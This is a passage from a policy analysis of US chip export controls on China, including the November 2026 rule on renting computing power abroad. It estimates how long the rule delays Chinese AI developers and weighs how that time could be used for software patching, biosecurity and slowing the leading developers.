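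Stanford University's AI Index found a much smaller gap. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model led by 2.7%, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Business Today (2026) quotes the report as concluding that the gap "has effectively closed". According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the latest leading models in offensive cyber skills.

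These results can all be correct, because easy tests show less of the gap between two models. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 to 97% on three sets of school mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5, a leading American model, scored 96 to 100%. On PortBench, a private test that asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. An average that includes many easy tests will show two models as nearly equal even if one is far better at hard work, and so will votes on ordinary questions.

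For a government concerned about dangerous capabilities, the lag of six to eight months on CAISI's tests is a better guide than the 2.7% figure. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and developers could not tune their models to the private tests. But CAISI is an American government body assessing Chinese competitors, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. CAISI's data on DeepSeek show the lag widening, while an independent index that The Decoder cites shows it roughly constant.

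### Why the same facts support opposite conclusions

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) and Asia Society reach opposite conclusions about the controls. Both accept that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, which is Asia Society's main point, and that Chinese laboratories have built competitive models with a fraction of the compute available to American ones, which is Chatham House's.

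Asia Society describes the shortage as the purpose of the policy. Its article reports that Chinese AI executives call computing power the one thing holding back their global competitiveness, and it points to services that have had to turn customers away. The executives are unnamed and have an interest in easier access to chips, so their statements are weak evidence. The difference in total compute is much stronger evidence of a shortage.

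Chatham House puts more weight on what Chinese developers have achieved despite the shortage. It argues that more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper inference have made chips less decisive, and that smuggling and abrupt changes in American policy weaken the controls further. Its main example is DeepSeek's models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests for which it compared costs. But American companies also save money by improving efficiency, so the controls are at most one reason Chinese developers work on it.

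Models can perform about equally well despite a large gap in training compute. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 scored 141.8 on Epoch AI's index, just above the 141.6 of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations to train its model and Anthropic about eight times as many. The estimates leave out distillation, which may explain part of the difference. At the rate the treaty proposal assumes, 10,000 H100s would complete a run the size of DeepSeek's in under five days, and China has hundreds of times that many chips. A national shortage therefore hardly limits a single run of this size. It mainly limits experiments, much larger runs and the number of customers that companies can serve.

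Partial enforcement makes the record even harder to interpret. Chinese models may have stayed close to American ones because chips matter less than American officials thought, or because the controls let too many chips through. Most legal chip imports came after the first rule, smugglers may have supplied a third of the compute inside China, and Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad until November 2026.

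Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done without controls. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to The Next Web, 23 times the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. With less money, Chinese companies would probably have had less compute than their American rivals anyway. If they would have had twice as much compute as they do now, the delay formula attributes 4 months of the lag to the controls, assuming physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples. If they would have had three times as much, the controls account for 6 or 7 months, nearly the whole average lag. If money was the real limit, the controls account for almost none of it.

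The effects of the export controls are hard to measure for the same reasons as in the lockdown studies. American officials tightened the rules partly because Chinese AI was advancing. They also restricted chips, tools and individual companies in quick succession, and Chinese developers had reasons besides the controls to save compute and use local suppliers.

### A before-and-after study of developers

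*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of American policy using data from GitHub, the main website for sharing software. It compares how often developers "forked" a project, or copied it to their own account to use or modify, in the weeks before and after four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip production; the export rules of October 2022; those of October 2023; and a further revision in December 2024.

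The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change among American developers as an estimate of what would have happened among Chinese developers without the policy, and subtracted it from the change among Chinese developers. For projects related to language models, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones, a difference of 0.131. In a second comparison, they also subtracted the difference for projects unrelated to language models, to remove anything that affected Chinese programmers in general. The divergence was largest around the export rules that directly limited compute.

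Jin and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards models developers can download and run themselves, as access to foreign technology became less certain. The design is better than a simple comparison of trends, but it has serious weaknesses. The group inferred each developer's country from the time of day and assigned the first 18 hours to China. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's are, those hours include the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. DeepSeek also released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 rule, within the study's five-week window, and excitement about the release could have produced many forks by itself. The effect is also small, about one extra fork per project every eight weeks.

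The group also found that Chinese researchers published more on saving compute after October 2022, for example on compressing models and making inference more efficient. This result is less convincing because the group measured the difference between the number of Chinese and American papers, and a general rise in Chinese AI research would produce the same pattern.

Chinese developers may nevertheless have turned to open models. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which used to keep some of their models closed, have become more open, and Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from one family in 2024. Chinese government policy already favoured open-source software before the chip controls, so it is uncertain how much the controls contributed. If they contributed much, that would be a drawback of the policy, because publishing weights makes a capability available to everyone, including people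 whom no chip restriction will reach.

The study measures what developers copied and wrote about, so it does not show how much later any Chinese company reached a given capability. Jin and colleagues also cite Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), a study of innovation and firm performance under American technology restrictions, as evidence that such restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own.

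### Controls imposed after capable models existed

Whether the controls came late depends on the capability. The October 2022 controls came two years after GPT-3 but before OpenAI released ChatGPT or GPT-4. The October 2023 rule followed GPT-4 by seven months. The H20 restriction of April 2025 came three months after DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so it could not take that capability away from anyone.

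The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index widened soon after the H20 restriction. In late July 2025, the best Chinese model in its data, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 145.3, 2 points below the best American model. In December the best Chinese score was still 145.3, but the best American score had risen to 154.0, a gap of nearly 9 points. The gap persisted from January to May 2026, when open-weight models, the strongest of which were Chinese, trailed by an average of 8 points.

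The wider gap may be an effect of the late restriction, but the evidence is thin. Each score has a margin of error of at least about 3 points. The gap also widened too soon for the restriction to be a convincing explanation, since companies that released models in late 2025 had probably trained them largely on chips they already owned, and the H20 is better suited to inference than to training. Several American companies released much stronger models in the same months, which would have widened the gap even if Chinese developers had lost no chips.

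The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by at most about seven months, their average lag behind American developers, and may not have delayed them at all. A longer delay would mean that Chinese developers would otherwise have overtaken the American ones, which is unlikely given the difference in investment. This estimate applies to controls that left large gaps, including the rented chips that are the biggest item in ChinaTalk's count. A stricter late restriction could have a larger effect.

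## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them abroad. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, Tencent had secured 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from a Japanese provider under contracts worth $1.2 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, described more than $21 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years.

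The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricted the rental of computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule is the clearest recent case of a broad restriction imposed late, because it covers nearly every use of the rented chips and came after Chinese developers had published the weights of models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Anyone with enough chips can keep running those models, but the rule can still affect how soon Chinese companies train better ones and how many customers they can serve.

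### What the rule requires

Anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will give companies from restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The customs and logistics firm Gomsa (2026) reproduces the definition of this unit. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

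TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 chips.

The usual round figure is 760. TPP leaves out memory, so 760 H200s count the same as 760 H100s.

This is a small installation by current standards. At the speed the treaty proposal assumes, the installation would need about eight weeks to complete a training run as large as the one behind DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025, and nearly ten months to match GPT-4's. A company below the limit could therefore reproduce a model from a few years ago but could not train a leading one. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

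An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share their workloads over a network as one. A company may still stay below the limit by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That could be enough to run a model for its own customers, but it would be a poor way to train a large one, since the chips in a training run constantly exchange results.

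The rule restricts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is therefore covered. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Exporters must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre's operator won't tell them, BIS presumes that the exporters know of a violation.

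The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. If a data centre begins to serve restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if someone else imported them. Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's guidance of May 2026 was more lenient. It confirmed that advanced chips for Chinese-owned companies needed a licence in any foreign country (BIS, 2026), but it let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

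Two other parts of the rule deal with smuggling and with chips that Chinese companies design themselves:

- **Five countries.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, whoever will use them. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales every month. Holland & Knight list a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.
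- **Chip factories.** Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS removed two ways of showing this when the designer is Chinese or comes from certain other countries. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and makers of phones.

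BIS also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the weights of certain AI models. The new policy therefore depends on controlling hardware.

The rule has two obvious gaps. First, a data centre needs no licence to provide computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Second, the rule does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States, because it regulates chips that are exported or change hands abroad. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though its analysts expect BIS to address this.

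### How much compute China rents

ChinaTalk estimates that China was renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, which made up about a fifth of its compute and about a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models. These shares imply totals of roughly 6 million and 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The second share is larger because rented chips tend to be in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

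In April, ChinaTalk had estimated 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents out of a total of 2.8 million, or more than a third. The share fell because ChinaTalk's estimate of China's other compute rose sharply, not because Chinese companies rented less. The analysts also built a new model between the two estimates, so the difference does not measure growth over those months.

All these figures are uncertain because cloud companies do not publish what each customer rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. According to the paper, the true figure is likely near the bottom of that range if press reports are accurate.

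The locations of the largest installations are better documented. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This should make enforcement easier, since inspectors could cover most of the known capacity by visiting those sites. But large sites are the easiest to track, so the true concentration is probably lower.

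Chinese companies were planning to use much more overseas compute. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have added about as much computing power as China was already renting. BIS returned the applications without a decision. In early November, before BIS issued the rule, Oracle dropped a deal with Tencent because American officials had raised concerns. Tencent would reportedly have leased 100,000 chips for five years. Some of the growth that the rule prevents might therefore not have happened even without it.

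### ChinaTalk's estimate of the delay

ChinaTalk, like the simple formula, defines delay as how much later Chinese companies reach a given level of compute because of the rule. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, wherever they are, because training a leading model takes a large cluster.

ChinaTalk's headline estimate is a delay of six months. The estimate depends mainly on the share of China's rented compute that the rule stops, which explains about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results. That share depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many companies evade the rule. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute stopped adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay corresponds to stopping roughly half.

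The simple delay formula gives much shorter delays. The table shows its results for losing part of today's rented compute, assuming China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Share of rented compute stopped | ChinaTalk's approximate delay by the end of 2028 | Delay from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | A little over 3 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | A little over 5 months | 2.4 months |
| 80% | A little over 8 months | 4.1 months |
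| 100% | A little over 10 months | 5.3 months |

One reason for the difference is that the simple formula ignores capacity that would have been added later. It removes a third of China's compute for training leading models and assumes the rented share would have stayed at a third. ChinaTalk compares what China would have by the end of 2028 with and without the rule, so it also counts chips that Chinese companies would have rented in the meantime. If renting would have grown faster than the rest of China's compute, the loss would be larger than a third. For the formula to give 11 months, rented chips would have to make up about 57% of the total by then.

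Slower growth would also lengthen the delay. If China's compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, which is plausible given how few chips Chinese factories can make, losing a third of it would set China back more than 10 months even if the rented share stayed the same. ChinaTalk's estimate is therefore reasonable, but it depends on forecasts of how much compute Chinese companies would have rented and how fast their other supplies will grow. Nobody can check the first forecast directly.

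A six-month delay shrinks to less than three months in effective compute if efficiency triples each year. ChinaTalk likewise expects a smaller effect on capability, because Chinese developers can learn from published work, distil American models or perhaps steal their weights.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies in two scenarios. In one, the American government takes a "transactional" approach, letting Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, the government firmly enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China.

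| Policy | US-China gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, strong growth in Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold at its peak | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Firm enforcement | 12-fold, up from 6-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Doubling the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold has the same effect as halving China's compute. By the simple formula, that is a delay of about 9 months in physical compute, or 4 months in effective compute. These figures reflect three measures together, so they overstate the delay the rental rule would cause alone.

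The result in 2030 depends heavily on how fast Chinese factories increase their output. If output grows slowly, the difference between the two policies (17-fold against 5-fold) equals about 16 months of growth in China's physical compute, compared with about 7 months if output grows quickly. Both figures assume China's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the American stock is the same under either policy.

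The argument about self-reliance depends on whether American restrictions make Chinese chip output grow faster. In the scenarios, firm enforcement with strong Chinese output leads to the same 5-fold gap in 2030 as the transactional policy with weak output. If the restrictions turned weak growth into strong growth, the United States would have gained nothing in relative compute by 2030, though it would still have had a larger lead in the years before. If Chinese output would have grown at the same rate anyway, firm enforcement would leave a larger gap whether that growth was weak or strong. Limits on chipmaking tools have held back Chinese production since 2022, which makes the second possibility more likely but does not settle what will happen by 2030.

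Rhodium Group thinks the government will probably adopt parts of both policies, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation.

### Does BIS have the authority?

American export law covers goods, software and technology, and renting out computing power does not give the customer any of these. BIS used to advise companies that its rules did not cover this service. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale reads BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and says it is unclear whether existing law allows every part of the rule.

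Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the rule but describes it as a break with the Commerce Department's earlier position. He told Hindustan Times that the department had considered such a measure in the mid-2000s, but that its lawyers had concluded it lacked the authority.

BIS tried to get around the problem by requiring licences for the chips rather than directly for the rental service. This is easiest to defend for new shipments, since export rules have long depended on what a buyer will do with the goods. It is harder to defend for chips that are already in a data centre and stay there, because BIS has to count a change of customer as a transfer. WilmerHale notes that for operators already serving Chinese companies, the rule does not even identify the prohibition that a licence would lift.

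If a court upheld the rule only for new shipments, Chinese companies could keep the chips they already rent but could not add to them. The simple formula gives a delay after a year of about 3 months in that case, compared with more than 5 months if they lost the rented chips too.

BIS also claims that an older rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about earlier deployments can be contested. The claims may still lead operators to stop serving Chinese customers before any court rules on them, since an operator that loses access to new American chips could lose much of its business.

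### Enforcement

BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year and will judge each one individually, but it has not said what factors it will consider. If it approves most of them, the rule will stop very little. Commerce will also have to enforce a rule that, according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. ChinaTalk thinks enforcement is in doubt partly because of Nvidia's influence. It reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid unresolved allegations of chip diversion and espionage, and that President Trump then pressed the board into reinstating him.

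The exception for recommender systems could also weaken the rule. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that company is ByteDance. Such a company uses many chips to recommend videos, but the same chips can train a language model, and an inspector who visits the building can't easily tell which task they are doing. The exception covers only systems used exclusively for recommendations, and BIS will have to decide how to check that.

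Chinese companies can also rent through intermediaries. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is suspected of supplying them to Chinese customers. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

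Checks by the chip seller are a weak substitute for a licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, Nvidia told data centre operators earlier in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Under that requirement, Chinese customers could use 49,000 of the H100s in a data centre with 100,000, about 65 times as many as the new rule allows without a licence.

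The United States also needs help from countries that earn money from these data centres. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats may persuade Malaysia or Singapore to cooperate more, but they add to the diplomatic strain the rule causes.

### The case for and against the rule

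Supporters regard the rule as overdue because renting let Chinese companies use chips that the United States would not sell them. Fedasiuk cites a White House claim that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could have got these chips only by renting or smuggling them. If this is right, the rented chips matter more than their one-fifth share suggests, because developers used them for their most advanced work.

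Rhodium Group attributes a broader argument to Anthropic and others who favour tight controls. They believe AI may soon do much of the work of developing its successors, so the present American lead in compute could be unusually valuable. They also argue that American companies can slow down only if Chinese companies do too.

Opponents, including Huang, see self-improving AI as another step in ordinary progress. They argue that renting keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and that restricting it gives those companies another reason to build their own. This argument is stronger for renting chips than for selling them, because an American company can cut off a renter later but cannot take back a chip it has sold. But it depends on the government being willing to cut customers off when it mattered, and by then they might already have trained the model.

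American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, published before the rule, raises practical doubts about export controls in general, citing smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies, the alternatives that rivals can develop and the cost to American companies. The November rule affects businesses with no connection to Chinese AI. Holland & Knight warn that designers of advanced chips in Israel and elsewhere will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that data centres could lose revenue and become less valuable as collateral.

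### The first weeks

Some Chinese companies tried to reserve data centre capacity before the rule appeared, according to a Reuters report of 12 November summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reuters' only sources were three unnamed people. Reserving early would have helped the companies under a ban on new sales, but it gains them little here because early contracts also need a licence after February.

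The effects reported so far are hard to attribute to the rule. VOA cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but was behind schedule, and that the restrictions could delay it to early 2027 or later. The rule explains the further delay more convincingly than the first, because it took effect only in November and gave existing providers until February. However, some data centres may have stopped serving Chinese customers early. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Bloomberg found unused rental capacity in Asia after the rules tightened.

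VOA's article also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Its second release would then come at least a year late, a much longer delay than ChinaTalk estimates for China as a whole. But according to the consultant Paul Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba depend unusually heavily on foreign data centres. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Triolo considers 2027 critical for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

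BIS confirmed in guidance on 1 December that some existing providers need permission by 17 February to continue, and that it will review their requests individually. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

Even good data from 2027 may not isolate the effect of the rule, because American developers have also been making their models harder to distil. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher, expects the barriers to distillation to slow Chinese companies' smaller updates first, and the rule to slow mainly new models. Tom's Hardware suggests that the two together could widen the gap between American and Chinese models to nine months. Delays to new models would be better evidence that the rule is working than delays to updates, although problems with Huawei's chips could also delay new models.

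## What the time gained can be used for

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, even a strict travel ban would have gained far too little time to prepare a vaccine. A delay may be more useful for AI if, as Pilz and colleagues expect, the developers with the most compute reach dangerous capabilities first. They expect this because most dangerous capabilities probably require very capable models. Smaller developers would follow as training gets cheaper, and in the meantime governments and companies could prepare, provided the leading developers warned them. Sastry and colleagues make a similar case, though Heim co-wrote both papers.

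The leaders can also help build the defences. A model better than the attackers' can look for flaws in software before the attackers find them. Even if both sides eventually have equally good models, a developer with more chips can run more copies, or faster ones. This is a reason to limit attackers' compute after a capability has spread, although a broad restriction also takes chips away from many defenders. But developers may not notice all of a new model's dangerous capabilities, in which case nobody starts preparing for the ones they miss.

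### Preparing for a capability instead of preventing its spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

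Toner objects that such a policy has to control a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, while the compute needed for it keeps falling. She imagines nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Her objection does not apply to limits on the most advanced models, which still need enormous clusters. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many developers can train the best models.

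For fixed capabilities, Toner would use the buffer to build defences. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it sooner. A month's earlier warning gives defenders as much time as a month's delay, without restricting anyone's access to chips.

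In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also favour adaptation. They argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control obstructs good uses along with bad ones.

The buffer may still be too short. Toner accepts that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that several threats could arrive at once. Defenders may also waste the time. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Organisations that have neglected these weaknesses for years would probably not fix them even if they had a few extra months.

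### Finding and patching software flaws

Early access to a strong model can help defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and developers fixed it before attackers exploited it. In 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

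Open-weight models had only partly caught up by late July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Kimi K3's results in the British and American tests. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On a simulated company network, however, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The buffer therefore remained for the hardest kind of attack but had begun to shrink for the other. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have had a smaller advantage.

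A simple calculation can show what a restriction would add. Suppose that attackers get an open-weight model five months after defenders get a comparable closed one, which is within AISI's estimate of the lag. A restriction on compute makes this eight months. The extra three months are roughly what ChinaTalk's estimate for the rental rule amounts to after allowing for better algorithms. Defenders need two months to find the flaws and write fixes, so owners have three months to install them without the restriction and six with it. If the number of unpatched machines halves every h months, the share still unpatched after t months is

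2^(−t/h).

The values of h in the table are assumptions that cover a wide range of systems.

| Type of system | Time for the unpatched number to halve | Unpatched when attackers get the model, no restriction | Unpatched, with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers that update automatically | 2 weeks | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Company servers | 2 months | 35% | 13% |
| Industrial equipment | 2 years | 92% | 84% |

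Three extra months help company servers most, because nearly all browsers would be safe even without the delay and most industrial equipment remains vulnerable regardless. The delay also matters a lot if defenders are slow to find the flaws. If they needed six months to find and fix them, then without the restriction attackers would get the model a month before the fixes were ready. With it, they would get the model two months after.

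The calculation assumes that the restriction slows whoever would have released the model. That is plausible for the rental rule, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights. If the weights are already public, the restriction adds no time for that model. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which helps them attack anyone who has not installed it. The next closed model will probably find more flaws, so defenders need the lead time repeatedly.

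Large organizations can use the time better than small ones. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A small hospital with old equipment may have nobody to do this work, even with access to the same AI model.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

A few months help less against biological weapons. A government with a plan ready could start screening DNA orders in that time and distribute protective equipment it already had. Building vaccine factories or a new system for detecting outbreaks would usually take much longer. A better model may not help enough either. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

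Restricting compute also gains practically no time against some biological models, because they need too little compute for the restriction to affect them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train. At the speed the treaty proposal assumes, sixteen H100s could train it in under two hours.

Toner doesn't extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because society has much less experience adapting to that kind of threat. A delay could still give researchers time to make the most advanced models safer before anyone builds more powerful ones, but only if the leading developers also slowed down. They are reluctant to do that while a rival is close behind.

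### Slowing a rival so that the leader can slow down

Amodei proposes using export controls to hold China back and gain time for safety work. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that if the controls put the United States two years ahead, American developers might spend six months of that lead on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it for safety research.

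In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. He instead wants American law to slow the leading companies by making them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop its successors. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies time to be careful. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end Chinese access to data centres abroad, protect model weights better, and adopt stricter measures against distillation.

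American developers' lead over Chinese ones is short compared with the time Amodei wants. He says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a chip restriction adds three months, American developers can give up three months of progress and keep their original lead. If they gave up a whole year while China continued at full speed, a 12-month lead would shrink to three months even with the restriction, and developers with a 6-month lead would fall three months behind.

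However, China might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slower American progress would slow China.

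American companies could also give up a lot of compute without being delayed much. By the delay formula, a company that moved half of its development compute to safety research would be set back by about 4 months. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American developers' compute or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

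ChinaTalk's estimate weakens the case for relying mainly on chip restrictions. Learning from the United States is worth about seven months to Chinese developers, while the rental rule may delay their capabilities by less than three. Effective protection of weights and research secrets could therefore add more to the lead than further limits on compute. But much of what Chinese companies learn comes from published research and casual contact between researchers, which is very hard to stop.

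A larger problem is that no one is obliged to use the lead for safety. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". American companies also compete with one another, and Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. A larger lead over China does little to help a cautious company whose nearest rival is American, which is a good argument for a law that covers all American AI companies.

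Voluntary delays have been modest and hard to verify. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the original training date or the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule.

Restricting China may also make it less willing to cooperate. The third step of Amodei's September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments, but China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage (2026, *The Race to What*). Bauschard also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and doubts that the United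 States could control AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi criticises Amodei for not explaining why he expects careful companies to be able to build such systems safely. He thinks the American lead is large enough for much more caution than Amodei proposes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support extending the lead to gain time, but are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm badly designed rules could do.

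Export controls can make it less risky for American developers to slow down, but they do not cause them to do so. The safety argument for export controls is therefore strongest when the government imposing them also requires its own developers to slow down, which the American government has so far not done.

### Narrower limits on models and users

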